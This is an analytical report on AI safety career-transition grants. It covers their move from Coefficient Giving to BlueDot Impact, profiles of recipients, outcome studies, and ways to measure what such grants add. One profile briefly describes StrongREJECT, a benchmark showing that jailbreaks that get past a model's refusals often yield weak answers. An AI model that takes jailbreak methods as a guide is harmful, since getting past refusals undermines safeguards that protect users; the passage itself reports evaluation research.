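| Evidence of ability | CV and transcripts | Recent achievements and samples of work |
| Other funding | Must be lacking or restrictive | No set rule, but the grant must improve the plan |
| Master's degree or doctorate | Yes | Generally no |
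| Other work during the grant | Allowed, but must be reported | Not allowed, even part-time |
| Contact during the grant | Reports of other income and changes of enrolment | Weekly updates and regular check-ins |
| Location | Any country | Any but 23 countries and territories |

BlueDot has loosened the need test. It asks what the grant would change, such as how soon the person could start or how ambitious the work could be, and does not require that the move be impossible without its money. This is closer to what a funder wants to know. The engineer with savings could pass by showing that a grant would bring the move forward by a year. But BlueDot will find such claims hard to check, because almost anyone can say that money would let them start sooner.

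The biggest change is that BlueDot generally will not pay for master's degrees or doctorates, which the programme was originally created to fund. BlueDot says a degree is not the most direct route into the work for most people, though it makes exceptions. The physicist in the example could still apply, ideally with a recent project to show, but BlueDot would probably turn the undergraduate away. Two of the four past recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles used their grants for degrees, so BlueDot might have refused both.

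There is a reasonable case for the new policy if powerful AI is coming soon. When Kairos, which trains people for AI safety work, began in 2024, it estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to start making a difference. It now estimates five to nine months, partly because more of them are leaving university or well-paid jobs to start at once (Kairos, 2026). Someone beginning a doctorate in 2026 would not normally finish until after 2030. But students can do useful work before they graduate, and some careers in law and government are hard to enter without a degree.

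BlueDot also cannot send money to China or India, which together have more than a third of the world's people. Coefficient Giving had accepted applicants from any country, although under its 2025 rules it might decline to make an award if it could not comply with local law.

The grant program has grown quickly under BlueDot. By November, BlueDot had awarded 84 grants worth $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000 each. The total is around 70% of what Good Ventures listed for transition grants between 2022 and mid-2025. Unlike Open Philanthropy, BlueDot publishes the number of grants as well as the total amount.

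People who want less than $20,000 can apply for BlueDot Impact's rapid grants, which pay for small projects and short periods of exploration. BlueDot raised the maximum to $10,000 in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* and has since doubled it. BlueDot's *Grants* now lists 1,359 rapid grants worth $4.3 million. BlueDot also has separate grants for journalists and for new organisations. Coefficient Giving once listed journalism school as an example of what a transition grant could cover, but had dropped it by 2026.

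### The earlier transfer to Kairos

Open Philanthropy had already handed over two similar programmes. Since 2022 it had funded student groups that meet to discuss AI safety or effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. At the end of 2024 it passed the effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had supported them before. It kept the AI safety groups for the time being because no other organisation was an obvious choice to take them over.

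Kairos became that successor in July 2025. Open Philanthropy wrote that it still thought the groups were doing extremely valuable work, but that their organisers had benefited from more active support than it could provide. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) explained that Kairos combined the funding with mentoring it was already offering. New groups receive $500 first and then draw up a budget with an experienced organiser's help. Groups that do not want a mentor can apply for money alone.

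Kairos promised to fund groups at similar levels to Open Philanthropy and to keep the bar for entry much the same. Groups without their own legal entity now get a payment card with a spending limit through a partner organisation, so the student in charge no longer has to receive the grant in a personal bank account and sort out the tax. Kairos's programme has since grown from 15 organisers a term to more than 100.

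Kairos largely kept the terms of the programme it took over. BlueDot took over transition grants, and its rule on degrees changed who can get one.

### For and against using intermediaries

Small grants take a lot of staff time for the money involved. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million. Even using Coefficient Giving's own lower figure for its AI safety work that year, the average grant would be over $1.5 million. An assessor would have to approve more than 20 transition grants of BlueDot's average size to give away that much.

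Staff have also been scarce. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, described two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, where he regularly saw proposals that probably deserved funding rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them. He estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world were doing this kind of work full-time. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* similarly warns that new money for the field could take years to spend. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.)

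Handing over a programme does not create more assessors, though. BlueDot had to look for someone to run its own grants only weeks before it took over Coefficient Giving's. It helps if the smaller organisation can hire people whom a large funder would not, or can do the work better.

Rose, who worked on the team that funded the student groups, called Open Philanthropy an "okay home" for the programme but did not think it could be an excellent one. An organisation that mentors students and holds retreats for them learns which groups are doing well, while Open Philanthropy mostly saw applications, which provide much less information. BlueDot has the same advantage with people who have taken its courses, and its weekly updates should show early on if someone's plan is failing.

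But that familiarity could also make selection less fair. An assessor may favour a former student whose work they know over an equally able stranger, particularly since BlueDot first designed its grants for its own network. Under its current rules, applicants need not have taken a course. BlueDot could show whether outsiders have the same chance as former students by publishing the success rates for both groups.

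Intermediaries do not necessarily make the field less dependent on one funder either. Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and it has given Kairos $50 million for two years, several times what it is known to have spent on transition grants. An intermediary that wants its grant renewed has good reason to choose people its funder would like. The move to intermediaries also left applicants with fewer chances. For a few weeks in the spring of 2026, someone in BlueDot's network could apply separately to both organisations, so if one wrongly rejected them, the other could still fund them.

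Coefficient Giving seems committed to the approach in other fields as well as AI safety. In its *Request for Proposals* (2026), published four days after the transition programme moved, it offered to pay for new funds in global health and said it wanted to help create an "ecosystem of regrantors". The argument from staff time is persuasive for transition grants, since a funder of Coefficient Giving's size can hardly study every request for six months' living costs. But it does not explain why support for degrees had to end as well. A doctorate costs more and lasts longer than a few months of independent study, so there would be fewer such grants to assess, and Coefficient Giving could have kept them.

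## What have recipients of transition grants done since?

Coefficient Giving has published the stories of four people who received transition grants, and all four now work on catastrophic risks. One tests AI models for the British government, one assesses whether AI agents can design proteins, and two work on AI governance. Very little is known about the other recipients. The closest comparison is a follow-up of 23 grants from a similar fund, about half of which met or exceeded expectations.

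### The four profiles

Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when a BlueDot course convinced her that AI safety was urgent. Her grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning at University College London and let her spend a summer preparing for it. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to Coefficient Giving, she now investigates whether these models show signs of misalignment, meaning aims their developers did not intend.

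During the internship she co-wrote StrongREJECT, a test of "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to help with something it should refuse. Researchers had often counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the chatbot did not refuse, even if its answer was useless. StrongREJECT also scores how specific and convincing the answer is. By that measure, many jailbreaks that had seemed very effective worked poorly, partly because the ones that got past a model's refusals also made it less capable. A developer who relied on the older tests could have spent time fixing the wrong weaknesses.

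Bryce Cai had co-founded a start-up that made computational biology tools easier to use. After health problems in 2023, he reconsidered his career and settled on AI safety. His grant covered three to six months of living expenses and a week at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. He intended to work through introductory projects in interpretability and related subjects, but dropped the plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. There he developed ABLE, a test of whether AI agents can use biology software on their own to design proteins, an ability that could help people develop medicines or make a biological weapon. SecureBio later hired him full-time.

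Cai's grant is a small example of why it can help to fund people instead of plans. If Coefficient Giving had held him to his proposal, he would have had to choose between the internship and the money.

Robi Rahman was a chemical engineer who had spent three years "earning to give" (taking a paid job to donate much of the income). His grant paid for four months of part-time study and internships while he finished a master's degree in data science at Harvard. He built a program that identifies endangered animals for WildTrack, a conservation charity. The project was unrelated to catastrophic risk, but it gave him practice in machine learning. He then helped research and write Stanford's *2023 AI Index Report*. From 2023 to 2025 he worked at Epoch AI, a research group, where he tracked the algorithms, investment and hardware behind advanced AI. He is now on the technical governance team at MIRI,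 one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

Cecil Abungu received two grants. The first, in early 2020, paid for a year in which he moved from constitutional law to AI governance. He spent half of it at what is now the Institute for Law and AI and half with a team at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The second, in late 2021, supported a doctorate at Cambridge on law and AI. The profile mentions no publications. The most concrete result it describes is his work at the Initiative for Longtermism in Africa (ILINA), which helps Africans enter AI governance research. Coefficient Giving also funds that programme, so its financial support for Abungu's career goes beyond the two grants.

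### What they think the money changed

Only two of the four profiles include the recipient's view of what would have happened without the money. Cai estimates that his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer. Abungu says he would probably have had to do other work to finance his doctorate. Neither says he would have stayed out of the field. According to their profiles, the grants let Souly leave her job without financial uncertainty and attend the university she preferred, and let Rahman study without financial strain. Without the grants, both might have made the same move more slowly or less comfortably.

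A fifth recipient, who later became a grantmaker, gives a similar account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds such programmes. The recipient would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but thinks the grant and a fellowship at GovAI, a research centre in the field, made them useful much sooner.

Cai's grant was small, covering three to six months of living expenses. If it prevented a delay of about the same length in his career, Coefficient Giving paid roughly his living expenses for each extra month of his work, which is less than an employer would normally pay. This estimate depends on Cai's own guess about the delay, which he gave to the organisation that had funded him.

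### The recipients nobody can trace

The four profiles don't show how often the grants succeed, because Coefficient Giving selected successes. It published them on the page where it invites applications, so it had little reason to include someone who ran out of money and went back to their old job. It has not published how many people it funded, how many of them left the field, or what happened to the applicants it rejected.

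If the average transition grant was as large as BlueDot's, about $63,000, then the nearly $7 million recorded for 2022 to 2024 went to just over 100 people. On that rough guess, the four known successes show only that at least about 4% of recipients succeeded.

The grant records do not fill the gap, since Open Philanthropy listed its early-career rounds only as lump sums. It also ran an earlier scholarship for people who wanted to pursue or explore careers in AI policy. Open Philanthropy's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers* puts the cost at $593,540 in March 2020. Open Philanthropy apparently meant to name the recipients, since it wrote that they had reviewed the page before publication and that it would update the page once it knew the full list. The page now names no recipients, and the only later event it records is that Open Philanthropy got $700 back in September 2020.

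The records therefore contain no more names to trace. The number of untraceable recipients is also unknown, but it is probably well over a hundred across all these rounds.

BlueDot Impact may be able to track outcomes better, because it requires a short report at the end of each grant and may ask for a follow-up later. But its programme began only in 2026, so recipients have had little time to use their grants, and BlueDot lists the number of awards but no results yet.

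### A follow-up of 23 similar grants

The Long-Term Future Fund, which also supports individuals and small projects meant to reduce catastrophic risks, has had more outside scrutiny. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) checked what had come of the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 grants at least two years later. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and assessed the other 23 through brief searches of Google and two forums where people in the field post their work.

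| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to those grants' share of the money (41%). He found the rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

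The result depends heavily on six grants about which Sempere found very little. If all six failed, the success rate is 48%, and if all six succeeded, it is 74%. These grants averaged about $48,000, against $30,000 for the rest, so the range is wider when weighted by grant size, from 41% to 76%. Sempere was at first inclined to treat missing information as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The same could be true of many transition-grant recipients.

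Sempere's categories also depend on what he expected of each grant. He rated Robert Miles's $39,000 grant to make videos about AI alignment as better than expected because Miles's average audience rose from about 20,000 views to 107,000. Sempere did not know whether the videos had led anyone to work on alignment. He rated a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow as having done as well as expected. The organiser said the grant had kept the centre going until 2020, but Sempere thought the case for the centre's impact was much the same as three years earlier.

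Neither of those grants was for a change of career, so the study is only a loose guide to transition grants. Someone who uses a grant to prepare for a job may publish nothing and still succeed. A more widely useful observation from Sempere is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to get significantly better results. This supports BlueDot's decision to ask for evidence of recent achievements. But a funder that applied the lesson strictly might have rejected Souly, who had taken an AI safety course but, as far as her profile shows, had not yet done any research in the field.

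Sempere kept nearly all his individual assessments private because he thought most of the recipients had taken sensible risks and that a bad public review could hurt them. Coefficient Giving may have a similar reason for not naming people, but it could still publish totals, as he did.

### Training programmes report higher figures

MATS, which had trained 446 fellows in four years, reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded safety start-ups. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* also found a figure of about 80% for nine fellowships, including MATS.

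Both figures probably make the programmes look more successful than they were. The nine-fellowship figure comes from public LinkedIn profiles. Its author sorted people quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and warned that the figure was only a rough indication. The author also estimated that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to mention a safety fellowship on their profile. On the extreme assumption that none of the missing alumni worked in safety, the true share would be 27 to 40%.

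A third-quarter 2025 survey of MATS alumni has a similar weakness, because only 123 people answered and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to do so. The published table shows 83 to 100% of respondents in each cohort at AI safety organisations, but the accompanying text gives a range of 50 to 80% or more.

In a quick review in 2026, Kairos identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. It did not publish a percentage, but the 80 are probably a small share of everyone it has trained, since it expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round of SPAR, its remote mentoring programme. Many of the others are probably students who are not yet looking for a full-time job.

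Even an accurate figure for MATS would be a poor estimate for transition grants. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, and many can already do research when they apply. For 12 weeks it gives them a mentor, a research manager, housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. A transition grant provides mainly money, and may support someone who is years from applying for a job, such as an undergraduate about to start a doctorate. When MATS asked its alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Someone studying alone on a grant can learn the skills but will find it harder to get the connections and the reference.

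The same person can also count as a success for several programmes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, began safety research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 and joined MATS the next year. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he recalls worrying whether moving into safety was financially responsible. Once he had a grant, "there was no excuse anymore", and he was encouraged that someone had bet money on him. But he says Apollo exists because of MATS, where he developed his research agenda and found his first colleagues. About 11% of the people in the nine-fellowship study went on to another fellowship, so adding up the programmes' successes would count some careers more than once.

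### What recipients risk

A transition grant is usually a single payment to cover less than a year, on the assumption that most recipients will find paid work in that time. Changing careers can easily take longer. Someone who has left a job and has no new one when the money runs out must live on savings, win another grant or return to their old career. Returning is probably easier for a software engineer than for someone who has left a profession with a fixed career ladder.

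Recipients of BlueDot's grants cannot keep even a part-time job, and if they find a full-time one, they must return whatever remains of the grant. This is fair to donors, but it means recipients cannot save the balance in case the new job doesn't last. Under the grant agreement, recipients are not BlueDot employees, and they have to work out their own tax.

Grant recipients also risk losing their funder. The FTX Future Fund, which supported many people in this field, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. Open Philanthropy later provided $753,162 for the career transition plans of people who had been relying on the fund. It is unclear who would provide similar help if Coefficient Giving withdrew, since it is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Abungu is especially exposed because Coefficient Giving has supported both his doctorate and the organisation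 he works for.

The job market is a more common problem. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, and reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Transition-grant recipients compete with these people for jobs, usually without the same credentials. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a 2026 survey of vacancies taken from employers' hiring systems, found 69 open roles. If each stayed open for about two months, there would be roughly 400 vacancies a year, or one for every five or six people finishing a fellowship. The survey missed some employers and counted Anthropic separately, and some fellows already have jobs, so the real ratio may be less severe.

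Many of the jobs are also out of reach for beginners. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements specified minimum years of experience, but the median among those was four. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that extremely selective hiring was keeping promising people out. It also found that automation was raising the standard people have to meet. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so the standard has probably risen further.

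Experienced professionals also find it hard to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' work in fields such as law, policy and technology, who called the move their most complicated career change. This may be partly because the available training does not suit them. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, despite broad agreement that research is not the most neglected kind of work. A lawyer or an experienced manager may therefore have no obvious next step after a few months of independent study.

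More funding for AI safety should eventually create more jobs. 80,000 Hours estimates that all donors gave the field around $9 million in 2017, a small fraction of what Coefficient Giving alone gives now. But some of the new money pays for more training, which adds to the number of applicants, and organisations need experienced staff before they can take on many beginners.

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* proposed insurance for people who leave other work to start projects that build the field. Anyone who failed and could not find another decent job would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The commenter expected this to cost little because the people worth encouraging would usually find work within a few months. Transition-grant recipients often have less experience, so insuring them would probably cost more, but they are less able to bear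 the risk.

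## Did the money change who entered the field?

The grants probably brought a few people into AI safety who would otherwise have stayed out, but most recipients who now work in the field would probably have entered it anyway. No known study compares either programme's recipients with the applicants it rejected, so the evidence is indirect. It comes mainly from two surveys of what influenced people's careers and from studies of scientists who narrowly won or missed a research grant.

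### Four effects a grant can have

A grant can bring in someone who would never have entered the field, speed up a move they would have made anyway, change what they work on, or keep them in the field longer. Someone who enters only because of a grant might add a whole career of safety work, whereas entering six months sooner may add only six months of it.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes nine people's accounts of what mattered most in their careers. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted an offer from the trading firm Jane Street. Partly because of a careers call with 80,000 Hours, he spent a year on AI safety internships instead. He might well have stayed out of the field otherwise. Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, thinks knowing people at Oxford who cared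 about AI safety saved her perhaps six months. It also led to a summer fellowship, so a small change in timing can have larger effects.

Only one of the nine, Marius Hobbhahn, named a personal grant among the most important influences. The others mostly credited friends, student groups, workshops, books and internships. The grantmaker who collected the accounts admits to cherry-picking them to some extent, so the proportion means little. But the accounts do show how many influences other than a grant could explain why someone entered the field.

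The value of starting earlier depends on how long there is to do the work. Starting a year early adds 5% to a 20-year career, but 50% if only the next three years matter, because the person gets three useful years instead of two. One commenter on the essay guessed that half of those who take up AI safety in the next year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability. Another had seen many people do useful work within a year of getting involved. If the first commenter is right, getting someone to start sooner could be worth almost as much as bringing in someone who would not otherwise have joined, at least for research.

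### Sixty careers, fifteen of them caused by grants

Suppose, using invented figures, that a funder makes 100 grants of $60,000 and 60 recipients go on to careers in AI safety. The $6 million total comes to $100,000 per career. But if 45 of the 60 would have had such careers anyway, the grants produced only 15 additional careers, at a cost of $400,000 each.

The grants may still have helped some of the other 45. Suppose a safety career lasts ten years and the grants affected the 60 people as follows.

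| Effect of the grant | People | Added years of safety work, or the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Entered only because of it | 15 | 150 |
| Entered a year sooner | 20 | 20 |
| Chose a topic that made their work a quarter more useful | 10 | 25 |
| Stayed three years longer | 5 | 15 |
| No change | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 210 |

The grants then added the equivalent of 210 years of work, at a cost of about $29,000 per added year. Crediting them with all 60 careers would give 600 years at $10,000 each, making the grants look almost three times as cost-effective as they were. Counting only the 15 new entrants gives $40,000 per added year, which is too pessimistic.

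The cost per added career is *c* / (*a* − *b*), where *c* is the cost of a grant, *a* is the share of recipients who have safety careers and *b* is the share who would have had safety careers without the grant. A funder can find *a* by looking up its recipients, but it can only estimate *b*, and small errors in that estimate can greatly change the cost per added career. In the example, *b* is 45%. If it were 30%, each added career would cost $200,000, and if it were 55%, the cost would be $1.2 million.

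Even when a grant did lead someone into the field, it may have added less than it seems. When qualified people outnumber vacancies, as they now appear to in AI safety, a recipient who gets a job may take it from someone nearly as good. The field then gains only the difference between what the two would contribute, unless the other person finds safety work elsewhere. This effect is smaller for recipients who found an organisation or start a new line of research, since they do not fill an existing vacancy.

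### What could each programme have changed?

The PhD fellowship probably had little effect on whether people entered the field. Nearly all its winners could have done a PhD without it, and most of those who now work mainly on catastrophic risk had turned to safety before they won it.

The fellowship more plausibly changed what some students worked on, since it freed them from depending on a supervisor's grant. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, describe a similar benefit for postdoctoral fellows of the NIH, the American funder of medical research. Applicants who don't win the NIH fellowship can often work on a mentor's research grant instead, so Heggeness and colleagues see the award's true value as the freedom for fellows to develop their own projects.

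But students with that freedom don't have to use it to work on safety. Jon Gauthier, for example, moved on to studying how the brain handles speech. Independence can also be a disadvantage. Heggeness and colleagues cite a study by Blume-Kohout, which found that graduate students with research assistantships did better at getting research-focused jobs than those on NIH fellowships or training grants. Students who work on a professor's project may get closer supervision than those with outside money.

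The fellowship may also have introduced students to people who later influenced their work. Judging by the nine accounts, such contacts can matter more than money. Dami Choi and Johannes Treutlein, fellows from different classes, wrote a paper together, but Choi's time on the Astra Fellowship is at least as likely to explain their collaboration.

The funding could have lengthened or shortened the time people stayed in the field. Five years of secure support might have helped a student finish a doctorate on an unfashionable safety topic, but it might also have delayed another student's move from university to a company's safety team.

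Transition grants are more likely to have affected entry and timing, because Coefficient Giving screened applicants for need. A software engineer without savings may be unable to spend six months studying unless someone pays. The few recipients who have estimated the effect mostly say the grant made their move faster or easier, not that they would never have moved without it. But they had all found work in the field. Someone who needed the grant to have any chance might also be less likely to succeed afterwards, and so less likely to appear in a published profile.

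### Two surveys by the funder

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing or considering work to improve the long-term future, including work on AI and biosecurity. It invited 242 people, and 217 (about 90%) replied. Each respondent received $200 for completing the survey, which probably took around three hours.

The response rate was very high, but the sample was deliberately unrepresentative. Open Philanthropy invited people whom it or its advisers knew and expected to do a great deal of good. As a guide, it told advisers to suggest someone if they would give up a $150,000 donation to another organisation to keep that person in the field. It also weighted each respondent by the expected value of their career, to see what had influenced the people it considered most promising.

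The survey measured influence in several ways. Respondents first named the four things since their early teens that had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background. They then rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. A little help counted for one point, ordinary help for three and a lot of help for ten, and harm was scored with the same numbers as negatives. Finally, they chose the three most helpful items from the list.

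Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, names the influences that ranked highest across these measures:

- 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford
- local and university effective altruism groups
- the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer, and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk

OpenAI, the discussion site LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, came next. No scholarship or grant programme is in either set. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55% of the influence that respondents credited to all groups.

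Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents chose influences from a list that included it, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. The survey was not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, so some respondents may have wanted to please it. Some may also have credited it with the work of organisations it funded, and people can mistake liking an organisation for having benefited from it. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth were inconsistent: they named a top influence, then left it out when choosing from the list and picked another item instead.

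Before the survey, Rose thought it plausible that a few efforts to bring people into the field were more than 100 times as influential as the rest. The differences in the results were smaller, with the best items scoring about 40 times as many points as the worst. This is some evidence against a single programme producing nearly all the benefit, but it does not show how unequal the recipients' achievements will be.

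The survey cannot show whether either grant programme worked. It mostly covered influences from 2015 to 2018, when Open Philanthropy had chosen only one class of fellows and had not launched the transition programme. It also left out nearly everyone who had considered this work and then done something else. If a grant helps one person in ten, a survey of successful people will include some who credit the grant but few of the nine it didn't help.

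*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a similar survey of 329 people that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023. The results mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when Open Philanthropy chose the last three classes of fellows and made the first transition grants. The table shows how many people, without prompting, named each of several influences among their top four.

| Influence | People | Share |
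|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| FTX Future Fund | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The published results don't list the fellowship or the transition programme separately. The 14 people who named Open Philanthropy may include some who credited a grant from either, but others may have been thinking of its staff or its other work. The low number is not strong evidence against the grants, because few people received one, whereas university groups reach far more people who could name them.

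Altogether, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy funded. This figure is better evidence for Open Philanthropy's field-building as a whole than for its grants to individuals. It is still probably too high, because Open Philanthropy found some respondents through field-building organisations and, as it recognised, its role in the survey might have influenced their answers.

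### Scientists who narrowly won or lost

Many science funders score applications and use a cut-off, which lets researchers estimate a grant's effect more reliably. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are usually very similar, so if their careers then diverge, the award is a likely cause.

*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all applications for these awards from 1980 to 2000. Winning an award led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. The effect may be modest partly because many unsuccessful applicants found other postdoctoral work.

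Heggeness and colleagues studied whether the NIH's postdoctoral fellowship kept people in research, using applicants from 1996 to 2008. NIH institutes did not always fund applications in order of score, which made it less reliable to simply compare applicants just above and below the cut-off. The researchers therefore matched winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. A fellowship raised the chance of later winning the NIH's main grant for independent researchers by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points. That implies 16 to 22 fellowships for each additional person who won that grant, or $800,000 to $1.1 million at the 2008 average of about $49,000 a fellowship.

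With an effect of that size, the PhD fellowship would have caused only about two of its 41 fellows to pursue safety careers, at a cost of $3.5 million to $4.6 million each. For transition grants of about $63,000, BlueDot's average, the cost would be $1.0 million to $1.4 million per added career. These figures are only illustrative, since staying in biomedical research is a different decision from moving into AI safety.

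*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) found much larger effects on later funding from a €250,000 Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates. Of the applicants who barely won, 26% later received a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who barely lost. Over eight years, the winners received about €180,000 more in funding, not counting the original grant. In 2018, 28% of the winners and 19% of the losers were full professors.

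Part of the difference arose because losing discouraged people from applying again. Only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. A quarter of the losers who applied were successful. At that success rate, about 15% of the winners would have received the grant, so their higher application rate explains roughly 5 of the 16 percentage points. Most of the rest presumably came from an advantage in the later competition, such as the prestige of the first award or more time to write a good proposal. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the grant led to more publications or citations.

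*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found a similar pattern among applicants for early-career medical grants in Britain. Winners received more research income afterwards, but overall they did not produce more work or better-cited work. However, women who won improved their citations more than women who lost.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a major NIH grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. Missing one added about a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers over the next five years were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners.

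Wang and colleagues concluded that failure had probably made the survivors stronger. The near-miss group may instead have done better because its weaker scientists were more likely to leave. To test this, the researchers removed some of the least successful winners until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the near-miss group still did better. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

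Suppose, for illustration, that each group starts with 50 strong scientists, 20% of whose papers are highly cited, and 50 ordinary ones, for whom the figure is 10%. If 40 ordinary scientists leave the near-miss group, the remaining 60 people average 18.3%. If 30 people leave the winning group at random, 35 of each kind remain. Removing another ten ordinary scientists leaves 60 winners who average 15.8%, so the near-miss group looks better even though nobody improved.

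These studies seem to conflict largely because they measured different things. A grant can increase later funding without increasing citations, as the Dutch one did. Career stage also matters, because a postdoctoral researcher who is turned down for a fellowship may join another laboratory, while a junior professor who is turned down for a major grant may struggle to run one. The NIH setback study compares the quality of work only among people who stayed, so it can find an advantage to being turned down even if rejection drove other good scientists away.

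The finding most relevant to transition grants is that winning early makes people more likely to keep trying. Someone who gets a grant may take it as a sign that they belong in AI safety, as Hobbhahn did, while someone who is rejected may give up. If so, part of any gap between grantees and rejected applicants would be harm from the rejection rather than benefit from the grant. Open Philanthropy turned down about 1,100 applications in the first four fellowship rounds. If rejection had put 1% of those applicants off safety work, that would be about 11 people, nearly as many as the fellows now working mainly on catastrophic risk.

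None of these studies shows whether money can persuade people to change subject, because the applicants were already biomedical researchers, or Dutch academics seeking support for their own work. The studies are better evidence about keeping people in a field than about attracting them to it. They also cover only applicants near the cut-off. An outstanding student may need a fellowship less than a borderline one, so the average effect on all fellows could be smaller than the effect near the cut-off.

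### A study the funder could run

Coefficient Giving could learn much more if it kept the applications and its assessors' judgements. It could start with the recipients who only just succeeded and the rejected applicants who came closest. A researcher who did not know which applicants had received funding would look up everyone in the same way, two and five years after they applied, and record whether each person worked on reducing catastrophic risk, when they started, what they worked on and whether they were still doing it. Those records would cover all four effects.

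Some rejected applicants would have found money elsewhere, but the study's comparison is still sound because the funder needs to know what its grant adds when other funders exist. A more serious problem is that assessors may have approved some people for reasons not reflected in their scores, as happened at the NIH. If they favoured an applicant because of an impressive interview, for example, that person might have done better than rejected applicants even without the money.

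Drawing lots would largely solve this. Assessors would still approve the strongest applicants and reject the weakest, but would choose at random among those they could not decide between. The funder would not need to spend more, because it could fund half of the borderline group. Choosing between applicants whom assessors cannot tell apart is already somewhat arbitrary, though some people might object to deciding careers by lottery. BlueDot, which now makes the decisions, could also ask applicants in advance what they would do if rejected, then check what the rejected ones did.

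Whether such a study could find anything depends on the number of people in it. A common aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is then roughly

2.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*))

where *p* is the typical share of people who enter safety work, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of funded and unfunded people. The table assumes that *p* is about half, which is the hardest case.

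| Funded people | Unfunded people | Smallest effect the study could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 44 percentage points |
| 41 | 41 | 31 percentage points |
| 41 | 164 | 24 percentage points |
| 100 | 100 | 20 percentage points |
| 300 | 300 | 11 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6 percentage points |

The fellowship was too small for this kind of study to detect anything but a very large effect. About a third of the 41 fellows now work mainly on catastrophic risk. If the study compared them with 41 applicants who narrowly missed selection, it would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if about three or fewer of those applicants also worked mainly on catastrophic risk. A fair comparison would include even fewer people, because not all the fellows were borderline choices.

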